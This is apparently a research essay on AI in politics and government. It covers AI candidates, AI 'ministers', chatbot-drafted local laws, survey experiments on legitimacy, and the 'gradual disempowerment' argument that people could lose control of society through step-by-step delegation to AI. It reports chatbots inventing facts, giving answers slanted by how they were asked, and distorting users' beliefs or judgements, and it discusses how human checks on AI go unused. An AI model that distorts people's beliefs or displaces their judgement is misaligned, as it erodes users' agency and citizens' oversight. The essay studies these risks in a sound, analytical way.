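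The paper distinguishes between AI that finds agreement among statements people have written and AI that writes a statement for them to agree on. Polis does the first and the Habermas Machine does the second. Sensemaker falls in between, because residents wrote and voted on the ideas but Gemini wrote the summaries. The Los Angeles options are closer to the second kind, because residents voted on text that experts and AI had produced from their comments.

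Enríquez and colleagues propose several safeguards. People should check whatever the AI writes, and participants should be able to report that it has misrepresented them. The AI should offer several options, since people can fixate on a single recommendation. Its help should be optional, and the design should sometimes slow people down so that they think before accepting an answer. In Los Angeles, for example, the organisers could have shown participants the 19 draft options before the vote and asked whether any of them combined ideas that should have been separate.

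These safeguards improve what officials hear but do not oblige them to act on it. When Bowling Green's results came out in April 2025, MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) observed that the real test was whether the government would act on them. Dore Hunt, the dairy farmer in Woodruff and Carlson's report, had stopped taking part in planning meetings because she expected the houses to go up whatever she said. The consultation brought her back. If the fields around her farm continue to disappear and nobody explains why, she could reasonably conclude that taking part still makes no difference.

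Making the results binding would be a poor solution as long as participants are self-selected. About 209 votes on each option should not decide how Los Angeles rebuilds, and the voters had not seen a budget. Weinberg suggests telling participants at the start how their recommendations will be used, perhaps as the basis for legislation, and then publishing officials' responses. He also wants independent evaluators to track the effect on policy.

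American federal agencies already have a similar duty to respond to comments when they make regulations. Warren County could adopt a version of this duty before it finishes its comprehensive plan. If the plan allows houses on farmland that most participants voted to protect, the planning commission could publish the vote next to its reasons for overriding it.

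## Who answered for the decisions, and whether citizens accept them

The table compares the main cases. The third column is a judgement based on the evidence in each case, since nobody has measured effective authority directly. For candidates who lost and systems not yet running, the table describes the plan.

| Case | Formal decider | Likely effective decider | Who could overrule it or switch it off | Who controlled the model or tool | How values went in |
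|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIC, Cheyenne | Victor Miller | VIC, if Miller kept his promise | Miller and OpenAI | OpenAI, with Miller's instructions | City documents and Miller's instructions |
| AI Steve, Brighton | Steve Endacott | Endacott and his volunteers | Endacott | Endacott's company | Voters' calls, which volunteers scored |
| Gaitana IA, Colombia | Two human legislators | Members who replied, and whoever ran the summaries | The legislators | Carlos Redondo and his team | Majority of members' replies |
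| Path to Rebirth, Japan | Koki Okumura | Okumura, as far as anyone can tell | Okumura | Unknown | No published method |
| Team Mirai, Japan | Takahiro Anno | Anno and his policy team, relying on AI summaries | Anno | The party's engineers | Interviews and suggested amendments |
| Diella, Albania | Public officials | Officials so far | The prime minister | A state agency, using OpenAI's models | Officials' criteria for each tender |
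| SKAI, Kazakhstan | The fund's board, including SKAI | Unknown | The government | The fund and a company it part-owns | Past board decisions and fund documents |
| Water meter law, Porto Alegre | Council and mayor | One councillor for the aim, ChatGPT for most details | The council | OpenAI | A one-sentence prompt |
| Data centre rules, Kingsland | City council | The city manager and ChatGPT | The council | OpenAI | Another county's rules |
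| Regulatory system, UAE | Cabinet and legislators | Officials who choose the measures | The cabinet | The government and its contractors | Chosen measures of each law's effects |
| US transport rules | Department of Transportation | Staff or Gemini, depending on the review | The department, and courts for a finished rule | Google | Statutes, prompts and public comments |
| Habermas Machine | The participants | Participants, from options the system picked | The participants | Google DeepMind | Written opinions, critiques and rankings |
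| Habermolt | Nobody, as debates bind no one | The agents' rankings | Users, for their own agents | The site's builders and some users | Interviews and stored profiles |
| Bowling Green | County government | Volunteer groups and planners | The county | Google | Residents' ideas and votes |
| Los Angeles fire pilot | State and local officials | Officials | Officials | Anthropic, for the first analysis | Comments, then votes on options |

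### Who signed, and who knew

SKAI is the only system in the table that may have a formal vote in binding decisions, and its board also had seven human directors in mid-2026. In every other case, people kept the formal right to decide. Wyoming officials would not print VIC's name on the ballot, and Albania's president made Edi Rama responsible for Diella. Citizens can therefore nearly always identify a person to hold responsible, but getting an explanation of a decision can be harder.

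The companies that supplied the models also had power that no voter had given them. OpenAI, for example, switched off VIC under its own campaign rules. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that technology companies already exercise something like public authority without the public's authorisation. His example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The board can make those decisions fairer, but it can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

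The same is true of OpenAI's campaign rules. Miller might have learned through a good appeals process which rule VIC had broken, but the people of Cheyenne would still have had no say in whether a candidate may campaign through a chatbot. Abiri wants institutions that the public already recognises to set such rules. If Wyoming's legislature had set this one, residents could at least have lobbied their representatives.

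There is no public evidence that the most publicised systems, Diella and SKAI, have decided anything. ChatGPT has had a more visible effect. It wrote most of two local laws, and in both cases at least some of the councillors voted without knowing who or what had written the text.

Incentives probably explain much of this. An AI candidate has to advertise the AI because it is the main thing they offer voters, while a councillor who wants a routine bill to pass has a reason not to mention the AI's role. Team Mirai is an exception, since it publishes its interviews and still wins votes.

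### Four tests from administrative law

Caputo draws lessons from the way American law supervises expert agencies, including a limited mandate, honest reasons and outside review. Wuttke and colleagues provide a fourth test, whether anyone can take the power back.

#### A limited mandate

When Congress delegates decisions to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be especially explicit if the question is of major importance. Miller planned to give VIC an entire office, and his instruction not to be "wishy-washy" would have been a poor guide to deciding, for example, whether to build a sewage plant.

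Team Mirai's Idobata chatbot has a much narrower job, since it only files proposed amendments for Anno to consider. If it ever accepted an amendment by itself, anyone could see that it had gone too far. Miller had set no limits for VIC, so nobody could have said when it had gone too far. Caputo also suggests that some decisions, such as rules for autonomous weapons, may need to stay largely or wholly with people.

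#### Honest reasons

An agency must give the reasons on which it actually acted, so the Department of Transportation would need real reasons for a rule that Gemini drafted. Porto Alegre's council did not have to justify its 30-day deadline in this way, so nobody discovered that the sponsor had no reason for it.

Caputo thinks AI could eventually do better than human officials on this test. Developers can monitor the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer, and researchers are learning to examine what happens inside a model. Neither is possible with a civil servant. But these methods need records to examine, and the department's seven-day deletion policy could remove them.

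#### Outside review

A company that loses an Albanian tender can already appeal to a review body. It should keep that right if Diella starts scoring bids, but using algorithms at every stage, as Rama has promised, could weaken it. If the same software scored the bids and prepared the analysis for the appeal, it could repeat a scoring mistake in the analysis.

Accounts of the Los Angeles fire pilot mention no independent body residents could complain to about the option that combined faster permits with denser housing. The vote was only advisory, so a formal appeal would have been excessive. A button for reporting a badly combined option, and a staff member required to respond, would probably have been enough.

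Wuttke and colleagues warn that human review can exist on paper and still fail, because reviewers trust the machine too readily or don't have time to check it. A review body could measure this by slipping a few deliberately wrong recommendations into its caseload and counting how many its staff catch.

#### The power to take it back

Kazakhstan's government could remove SKAI from the fund's board at any time. The human directors still attend the meetings and vote, so the board could continue without it.

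The Department of Transportation could stop using Gemini just as easily, but if it had drafted rules that way for ten years and never replaced the lawyers it has lost, it might have nobody left who could write a rule about truck brakes from scratch. Wuttke and colleagues point out that money already spent can also make a delegation hard to reverse, even when the system performs badly. The department could guard against losing the skill by having staff write one rule in ten without AI, which would also show whether Gemini saves as much time as its supporters expect.

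### Why a forecast is not a vote

In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, a supercomputer called Multivac interviews one American, the "voter of the year", and uses the answers to work out who should run the country. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) use the story to ask why an accurate machine should not replace elections. They answer that legitimate power depends on informed consent, which people can give only to a procedure they understand, share in equally and can contest.

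Even a machine that knew everybody's preferences perfectly would not know what the group wants. Revel and Pénigaud illustrate this with seven voters and three options. Suppose the options are a swimming pool, a library and a car park:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Pool | Library | Car park |
| 2 | Library | Car park | Pool |
| 1 | Car park | Library | Pool |

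If only first choices count, the pool wins with four votes out of seven. Another common method, the Borda count, gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. The pool then gets 8 points (4 × 2) and the library gets 9 (4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1), so the library wins. Both methods are reasonable and use the same seven rankings. Somebody has to choose between them, and in an election the voters can know which method was chosen before they vote.

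People's preferences also depend on how they are asked. A man might support a homeless shelter in a secret ballot and oppose it in front of his neighbours. A model trained on his public statements would predict that he opposes it, which may not be what he really wants.

#### Understanding the count

Most adults can understand how an election works when each person has one vote. Revel and Pénigaud argue that the rules must be evident to everyone, and that everyone must know they are evident to everyone else. If an LLM read a million interviews and announced a new tax rate, citizens could not have that assurance, even if it had weighed every interview equally.

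They compare several methods and find that the ones best at handling free-form opinions can be harder to interpret. They rate Polis, which counts votes on short statements, as interpretable and the Habermas Machine as "somewhat" so. They propose their own tool, in which an LLM helps people think through an issue and then summarises those people's views directly. They rate this tool as not interpretable, which is one reason they want such tools to inform decisions, not make them.

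Participants quoted in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) judged a decision partly by whether they could see how it was made. In one version of the experiment, seeing how people voted did the most to make the result seem legitimate, and one participant liked that "my vote counted just as much as everyone else". Others wondered whether the percentages shown were real. These comments don't show how common each view was, but they suggest that publishing a total may not be enough if people can't check where it came from.

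#### Contesting the result

Suppose a housing association replaces its tenants' vote with a forecast, which predicts that a tenant called Maria would accept a 4% rent increase. Maria then says she wouldn't. In a vote, her objection would count as much as anyone's approval. Under the forecast, the association could treat it as a prediction error, or tell her that the model's prediction reflects her considered view better than her own answer does.

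Revel and Pénigaud see a similar danger for whole countries. A government that claims to know exactly what the people want can treat its opponents as mistaken about their own wishes. Elected governments make such claims too, but the opposition can try to prove them wrong at the next election. If a system were so clever that nobody felt qualified to disagree with it, people would have no practical basis for refusing consent.

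#### The reply that outcomes count

Legitimacy depends on outcomes as well as procedure. A council that held a fair vote and then poisoned the town's water would soon lose much of its claim to govern. Revel and Pénigaud accept that good outcomes matter to some extent.

Votes can also leave out most of the people they affect. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) gives the example of Aarau, Switzerland, where only 1,703 of 14,310 eligible citizens (12%) voted on local projects. The result might have been different if the others had voted, and the paper explores whether AI representatives could estimate their choices. It also acknowledges that some people abstain for good reasons. If a resident abstains because she thinks the vote is a sham, counting her as a predicted supporter of a new playground would misrepresent her protest as support.

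A forecast would be more useful in Aarau as a check on the vote. The town could publish both results. If they differed widely, it could keep the ballot open for another two weeks and send volunteers to neighbourhoods with low turnout.

Defenders of prediction could also point to central banks, which set interest rates without a public vote. People tolerate this partly because they expect better results than politicians would achieve. But legislators gave the banks that job and can change it, and voters can replace the legislators. Good outcomes can justify delegating decisions this way, perhaps even to an AI system, as long as voters can still end the arrangement.

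### Survey experiments on trust, control and willingness to take part

Whether people would accept AI in government is a separate question, about sociological legitimacy, and researchers can study it with experiments. In a study published in 2025, Wuttke and colleagues registered their hypotheses and then surveyed 1,198 people in the UK. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, one each on taxes, welfare benefits and bail. In some descriptions, people did the work. Others had AI doing it and listed the advantages. Some of the AI descriptions also included a paragraph on the risk that the government would come to depend on the AI, that citizens could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

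The benefits alone raised participants' average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but they also strengthened the feeling of losing control over it, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The warnings had a larger effect. The feeling of lost control rose to between 5.36 and 5.43, trust fell below its level in the human version, and between 66% and 71% of participants wanted the state to use less AI.

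This supports the prediction that AI in government could lose support as people learn more about it, but no version of the experiment warned that a human tax inspector can also be inscrutable or difficult to challenge. Adding such a version would show how much of the reaction was to AI and how much was to reading about an unaccountable government. Participants also answered straight after reading, so the experiment can't show how long the effect lasts.

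The results give officials an incentive to understate the risks of their AI systems. An agency that describes those risks honestly may lose trust that a less honest agency would keep, at least until the public finds out. That is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory.

#### The German survey on deliberation

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025, with quotas to match the adult population. They described 12 tasks in running a public discussion, such as summarising arguments, translating and checking facts. Each participant read descriptions of six tasks, three done by an AI and three by a person, and said how interested they would be in joining the discussion.

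Interest was 0.30 points lower when an AI did the task, and people's ratings of the discussion's quality were 0.29 points lower. Both gaps are modest: about 0.15 standard deviations for interest (which had a standard deviation of 1.98) and 0.22 for quality.

People were wary of AI summarising arguments and combining opinions, the tasks that researchers tend to consider most promising. They were less wary of AI checking facts, even though LLMs can make up false information.

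The average also combines two different responses. People who saw large benefits in AI were at least as willing to join an AI-run discussion as a human-run one, while sceptics were less willing. This could distort consultations such as Engaged California's on AI and jobs, where staff used an LLM to analyse the comments. If workers who distrust AI stayed away because of the LLM, the state would have heard too little from the people with the most to complain about.

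The German results seem to conflict with the Habermas Machine study, whose British participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that experience may explain the difference, because their participants only read about AI, while the Habermas Machine participants used it. The British participants had also already agreed to take part, whereas the German survey asked about the decision to join.

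A later experiment casts some doubt on the idea that experience with AI will make people more accepting of it. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports that Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv gave more than 1,500 workers tasks from either a human manager or an algorithmic "AI boss". Weeks later, this had made little difference to the workers' views on AI in government decisions. Factual information about the technology changed their opinions much more. But working for an algorithm is quite different from having one summarise your opinion fairly, so a public discussion that uses AI in this way might still have more effect.

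### Support for AI politicians, in surveys and at the polls

In *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025), Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara surveyed people in the UK and Japan in November 2024 about two uses of AI in parliament. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support).

| Country | People | AI helps members of parliament decide | AI or robots decide for politicians |
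|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 990 | 2.12 | 1.40 |
| Japan | 2,117 | 2.48 | 2.21 |

All four averages are below the midpoint of 3. Nearly four in five British participants chose the lowest possible score for AI taking decisions. University graduates in the UK were more favourable than others to AI assistance but less favourable to AI deciding, so at least some people seem to distinguish between the two.

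Support is much higher on other questions. A 2021 poll of 2,769 people in 11 countries by Spain's IE University found that most Europeans wanted algorithms to replace some members of parliament, although 69% of British participants were opposed (Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021)).

In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, about 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. Yet only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide matters in their community, while 50% wanted one that would help them understand the issues and leave the decision to them. Participants were mostly under 35 and all had internet access, so they probably weren't typical of their countries.

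Another of the project's questions comes close to directly testing Revel and Pénigaud's argument. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 66% of people said it should never set the rules everyone lives under. Many people seem to share the philosophers' view that accuracy does not create a right to decide. But only 8.4% wanted another human to decide community matters for them, so some of the apparent opposition to AI may be a dislike of having anyone else decide.

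*Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its earlier surveys, reports that 58% of respondents said AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives. Small changes in a question's wording may affect such results a great deal, so it would be unwise to quote any single figure as the level of support for AI politicians.

Support for AI in politics has been far lower in elections than in surveys. AI Steve got 0.3% of the vote in Brighton a few months before Pickering and colleagues found that roughly one in five British people did not completely reject AI taking decisions for politicians. Voters who chose AI Steve gave up the chance to help a candidate who might win, a tradeoff that survey respondents did not face.

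Team Mirai's result shows that votes can also make AI look more popular than it is. The party won 3.8 million list votes in 2026, but that was under 7% of the total, and many of those votes may have had more to do with tax than with AI. The average Japanese participant was lukewarm even about AI that merely assists politicians.

Surveys and elections don't show how people behave after an AI system has decided something about them. If Albania starts using Diella to score bids, it could tell a random half of the losing companies that software had scored their bids, tell the rest later, and compare how often each group appeals. All the companies would need to know before the deadline for appeals, but even a week's delay could be informative.

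## Whether the cases show gradual human disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system trying to seize it. Governments, companies and individuals would each hand over a little more work and judgement to AI because it was useful at the time, until people could no longer steer the result. Some of the political experiments look like early steps, since chatbots have settled legal details that no official had thought about. But much of the argument concerns money, jobs and force, which the experiments barely touch.

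### How people could lose influence without a takeover

The argument has five steps:

1. Governments and markets serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Governments and companies also need people to work, pay taxes, staff the police and obey most laws voluntarily, so they can't neglect them too badly.
2. As AI learns to do more of this work, institutions need people less.
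3. Competition rewards those who delegate. A company that insists on human checks loses customers to a faster rival, and a country that does so risks falling behind its neighbours.
4. People's influence drains away, even if elections continue. Losses in one area cause losses in others, as when companies that profit from automation spend the money on lobbying against limits on it.
5. People struggle to recover their influence, because that would take the money, skills and bargaining power they have lost.

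People gain a lot from being needed, which is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed its people. If a government orders the police to clear a square full of striking nurses, some officers may refuse, perhaps because their sisters are in the crowd. A government that expects this has a reason to negotiate. If drones could clear the square, the nurses would still have the vote, but they would have lost the power that came from the government's reliance on the police, which no constitution mentions.

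Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than before but have little say in how their society develops. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms.

In the milder version, politicians would still pass laws, but they would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. There are early examples of all three. The UAE plans to have AI suggest amendments, ChatGPT wrote most of Porto Alegre's water meter law, and South Korea's president has cited a chatbot on what his country's law requires.

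### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues use "rentier states", whose governments get their money largely from sources such as oil, to show what can happen when a government depends less on its citizens. A government that relies on taxes has to keep its citizens productive and fairly cooperative, and taxpayers tend to ask what they are getting for their money. An oil-rich government can worry less about this and spend its income on keeping the army and powerful families loyal. If AI did most of a country's work, the profits from AI could have the same effect as oil revenue.

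Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood to show how the tax base could shrink. The most a government can raise from taxes on work, as a share of national income, is:

maximum share = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and software, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when the tax on it rises. If α is 0.4 and ε is 0.5, the maximum is 0.6 / 1.3, or about 46% of national income. If AI pushed α up to 0.9, the maximum would fall to 0.1 / 1.05, or less than 10%.

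Irwin and colleagues propose to replace some of the lost revenue with a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. The tax could pay for schools, but it would not by itself restore citizens' bargaining power, because a government that relied on it would depend on AI for income, as an oil state depends on oil. The proposal partly avoids this problem by taxing only final consumption, so the government would still need people with money to spend.

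Oil income doesn't always make a government unresponsive. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and remains one. Irwin and colleagues also exaggerate when they say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Saudis live comfortably but cannot vote out their rulers, which is closer to relative disempowerment. AI could weaken citizens more than oil does in one respect, because it could replace the soldiers, police and clerks that an oil state still needs.

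Kazakhstan and the UAE both earn a great deal from oil. Ordinary people there had little control over the sovereign wealth fund or the writing of laws before AI was introduced, so SKAI and the UAE's regulatory system cannot have caused that lack of control.

### What would count as evidence in politics

*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests tracking how complex laws become, how large a role AI plays in policy, courts and security forces, and how much democratic processes still influence outcomes. The political experiments are too new and scattered to provide such a record. They can still show smaller signs of the same process: authority moving to AI in practice, checks going unused, people losing skills, and the change becoming harder to reverse.

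*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between three ways in which AI could disempower people. AI systems could actively exercise power over them (domination), undermine their ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the main role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). The political cases are mostly relevant to disenfranchisement, and on a very small scale.

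#### Effective authority

The two local laws are the best evidence that effective authority has moved from people to AI. ChatGPT set a 30-day deadline in Porto Alegre that the bill's sponsor could not explain, and it wrote most of the data centre rules in Kingsland, Georgia. But in both places a person chose the aim, and the council could have changed any line. A working Diella or a SKAI with a decisive vote could have far more authority than ChatGPT had in these cases, but there is no public evidence that either has decided anything.

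Two laws also can't show a trend. Finding one would require following the same council for several years and asking its members to explain the main choices in each ordinance they passed. If they could explain 35 of 40 choices in 2026 but only 20 of 40 in 2030, they would be losing control, even if the ordinances had become better written.

#### Checks that go unused

Only eight of 91 people on Habermolt ever revised an opinion that their agent had submitted for them, and Porto Alegre's council unanimously passed a bill written by AI. Other evidence points against disempowerment. City staff in Washington state caught facts that ChatGPT had invented, and lawyers in the US Congress spend long hours repairing chatbots' drafts.

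People who don't check the AI's work aren't necessarily inattentive, since some have nothing to correct. It would be more worrying if people stopped checking while the number of errors stayed the same, but none of the cases includes figures for both.

#### Lost skills

People can lose a skill without losing any power. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go where they like with GPS. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) describes "capacity dissolution" as the more serious loss. This happens when an institution's documents and decisions still look good, but the people who rely on them can no longer explain, challenge or repair them.

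By that standard, a council could safely forget how to number the clauses of an ordinance, but it would be in trouble if nobody could explain why a resident had to wait 30 days for a water meter or judge whether ten would be better. Porto Alegre had not reached that point. The bill's sponsor could presumably have compared deadlines if he had tried, and the council's drafting staff still knew how to draft bills.

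The House office that drafts bills and the Department of Transportation have both lost expertise, but AI is not the obvious cause. Experience in the House office was falling before ChatGPT came out, and the department's lawyers left as its staff shrank overall. The loss of staff may instead be a reason to use AI, as it was for the communications team in Everett.

That could start a cycle. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, until people no longer have the expertise or standing to contest what AI decides. The theory concerns government around 2049, with AI far more capable than the chatbots in these cases. The Department of Transportation has cut its staff and plans to fill the gap with AI, which would fit the theory if the department then saw no need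 to hire again.

#### The cost of going back

Sweden is a recent test of how easily a government can drop an AI product. On 26 October 2026 it barred staff from using the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude because of data security concerns (Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why*). The block covers the Government Offices, which serve the prime minister's office and the ministries, according to PCWPlus' *A svéd kormányzat blokkolta a ChatGPT-t és a Calude-ot biztonsági okokból*.

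Government staff may still use Microsoft's Copilot, however, and some can still reach ChatGPT and Claude through an internal platform, according to InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026). The block shows that a government can change suppliers or restrict access at short notice, but because staff still had chatbots, it doesn't show how well Swedish officials would manage without any.

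An office could test whether working without AI is getting harder by switching off its AI tools for one week a year and recording what goes wrong. If letters to taxpayers went out a day late in 2027 and three weeks late in 2032, working without AI would have become harder. None of the cases includes two such measurements, so none can show that this is happening.

### Leaders who consult chatbots

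A leader can also give AI influence informally by asking it questions. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he used tools such as ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat "quite often" for a second opinion. His questions included "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" (MaltaCEOs' *Swedish Prime Minister says he uses AI for a second opinion*).

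Under the headline *We didn’t vote for ChatGPT* (2025), The Guardian reported that technology experts had criticised him and that one newspaper had accused him of falling for "the oligarchs' AI psychosis". His spokesperson replied that no sensitive information went into the chatbots, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. That may reassure people who worry about leaks, but it doesn't address the issue in the headline, which is who governs.

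Kristersson's questions were sensible. A prime minister whose aides all belong to the same party may rarely hear the opposite view, and a chatbot can supply one in seconds. But if he asks what other countries have done about, say, hospital queues and the answer leaves out the best example, he may never consider it. He would still make the choice, but the chatbot would have influenced which options he chose from.

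#### "I asked Gemini"

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, went further on 21 October 2026 by publishing a chatbot's answer. He wanted the heads of the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service to attend cabinet meetings. Opponents said this would threaten the independence of investigators who might have to look into the president or his allies. According to the answer Lee posted under the heading "I asked Gemini", their objection contradicted the Government Organization Act, which puts both agencies under the president (Yi (2026), *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*).

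The opposition replied that AI answers could not justify government decisions. Yi reports that Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of the small Reform Party, asked on Facebook why Gemini should not simply replace a president who consulted it to govern. A report in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, 이 (2026), *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적*, describes criticism that the president had relied on a private company's AI when he could have presented a formal legal review.

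Several of the president's opponents also consulted Gemini. Kim Jae-won of the People Power Party asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality and got a warning that it could. His colleague Na Kyung-won got a similar warning and accused the president of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question". The party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, said he got an answer from Gemini that the president's suspended criminal trials should "of course" resume.

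The answers about cabinet meetings may be compatible, because an agency can be legally under the president while his supervision still makes people doubt its independence. The president asked about the law and Kim asked about public confidence, so each got an answer that helped his own side.

Lee's office said he had used Gemini only to check legal facts, and the timing supports this. He had been calling for the agency heads to attend since January, and one of them had attended the day before the post. Gemini therefore supplied an argument for a decision Lee had already made. The episode is weak evidence that effective authority had moved to AI, although Coglianese summed up the public reaction for NPR as "We elected a president, not an algorithm". It does show politicians on both sides using an American company's product as an authority on Korean law.

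#### Why this use is hard to see

An AI minister needs a name, an announcement and usually some legal document, so journalists and courts know where to direct their questions. A leader can consult AI privately on a phone without any of these. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, reports that US President Donald Trump told reporters he used AI but replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that," when they asked how.

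Other examples became public because politicians mentioned them or somebody made a mistake. Senator Tommy Tuberville told a newspaper that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Staff of Anna Paulina Luna, a member of the House, accidentally left text from Claude in the summary of an amendment to a defence bill.

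Even complete chat logs might not show how much a chatbot influenced a decision. A president might read two memos, talk to a minister, ask a chatbot and then change her mind, without knowing which had persuaded her. The reaction to Lee's post also gives other leaders a reason to keep such conversations private. If more of them do, the public could see fewer examples of AI advice even as leaders' use of it grows.

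### Measuring disempowerment in chatbot conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, used privacy-preserving software to look for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations between ordinary users and Claude. They looked for chats that could give people false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values.

In a political example from the paper, a person who wants to save a forest from developers has no time to write to the authorities, so she asks an AI to draft her public comment. If the draft misstates her position and she sends it, her action no longer matches her values, even though she could still have written the comment herself.

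The most common severe problem, a strong potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, which could still mean hundreds in every million. The risks were highest in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the AI's words unchanged. A few, including one who said "it wasn't me", later regretted sending such messages.

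Moderate or severe cases became more common among user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of people who give ratings may have changed. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trained its chatbot mainly to please people could make the problem worse. Some users, though, may like having someone else decide.

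These figures are weak evidence about politics. The study rated single conversations and usually could not track what people did next, and one minister's question about a tax could affect more people than a thousand questions about dating. The political argument could start from Sharma and colleagues' expectation that people who work with AI will outcompete those who work alone, before AI replaces either. For example, a councillor with a chatbot could introduce ten bills while a colleague wrote one, but the ten might reflect the councillor's own values less well.

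### What the political cases leave out

None of the experiments replaced soldiers or police, or made a government noticeably less dependent on its citizens' taxes or labour. Albania collects the same taxes whether Diella or a committee scores a tender, and Bowling Green still needs its teachers and bus drivers even when software sorts their ideas. The cases therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the oil-state comparison will hold.

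The cases also provide little evidence about whether competition pushes governments to delegate to AI. The UAE wants to change laws faster and the US Department of Transportation wants to produce more rules, but no government in these cases fell behind because it refused to delegate. Some may never face that pressure. Cheyenne, for example, won't close like an uncompetitive company if its mayor insists on reading the documents himself. Competition is more likely to matter in defence and in the economy, where a slow country could lose a war or an industry.

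If the argument is right, the most important evidence may come from outside politics, such as a fall in workers' share of national income or an army that needs far fewer soldiers. A country could be well on the way to disempowerment without any AI candidates or ministers, and even having an AI minister for every department might pose no danger if people still did the work and paid the taxes.

### Objections to the argument

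#### People have always delegated

Legislators have long adopted bills that aides or lobbyists wrote, and voters delegate nearly all lawmaking to legislators. Yao explains that people can still keep control because journalists, courts, schools and opposition parties help them understand, criticise and replace their representatives. Delegation to AI could be just as safe as long as people still have this help.

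The concern is that AI could also replace the people who check political decisions. If one chatbot drafts a law, another summarises it for the newspaper and a third advises the opposition, all three could overlook the same clause. AI also differs from earlier delegates, who were human. A lobbyist has to live under the laws he writes, and a civil servant can resign in protest. For now, though, most of the cases do not show disempowerment, because the people who could correct the AI are still there.

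#### Voters rejected AI candidates

Voters seem reluctant to hand an office to an AI when someone asks them to. VIC won just under 3% of the vote in Cheyenne, and AI Steve won about 0.3% in Brighton. In the British survey experiment on AI in government, people felt less in control when they read that AI was doing the work.

When voters reject AI at the polls, they protect formal authority much better than effective authority, because gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone asking them. Kingsland's residents did not vote on whether ChatGPT should write their data centre rules, and Swedes learned from an interview that Kristersson was asking AI for second opinions.

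#### Society would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks it leaves out the strikes, political movements and conflicts through which people have often changed the course of a technology. People also act on what they expect. For example, customers can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they believe it is about to fail. In the same way, fear of AI could cause an upheaval before AI is capable enough to justify it, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

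Recent events give some support to the idea that people would notice and resist, including the reaction to Lee's post and Maggy Krell's proposal to limit AI in California's lawmaking. Kulveit and colleagues considered this, but answer that each company and country would still gain by delegating, so people might fail to coordinate. Jedlička is right that they don't work out how serious opposition would change the outcome, but people can only oppose what they know about. Koreans could argue about Gemini because their president had published its answer.

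#### Delegation can widen participation

Bowling Green's online consultation reached far more people than the county's public meetings do. Kulveit and colleagues would welcome some uses of this kind. Their proposals include faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests and can keep up with other AI systems.

However, people can take part without gaining any influence. For example, thousands could send in ideas and the county could still build what it had already planned. Kulveit and colleagues add that even direct democracy might not be enough, because AI could change what people want before they vote.

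#### None of the losses is permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic means of recovering their influence. None of the cases comes close to meeting that condition, since Porto Alegre can repeal its law, Kazakhstan's government can remove SKAI from the board, and Team Mirai's voters can choose another party.

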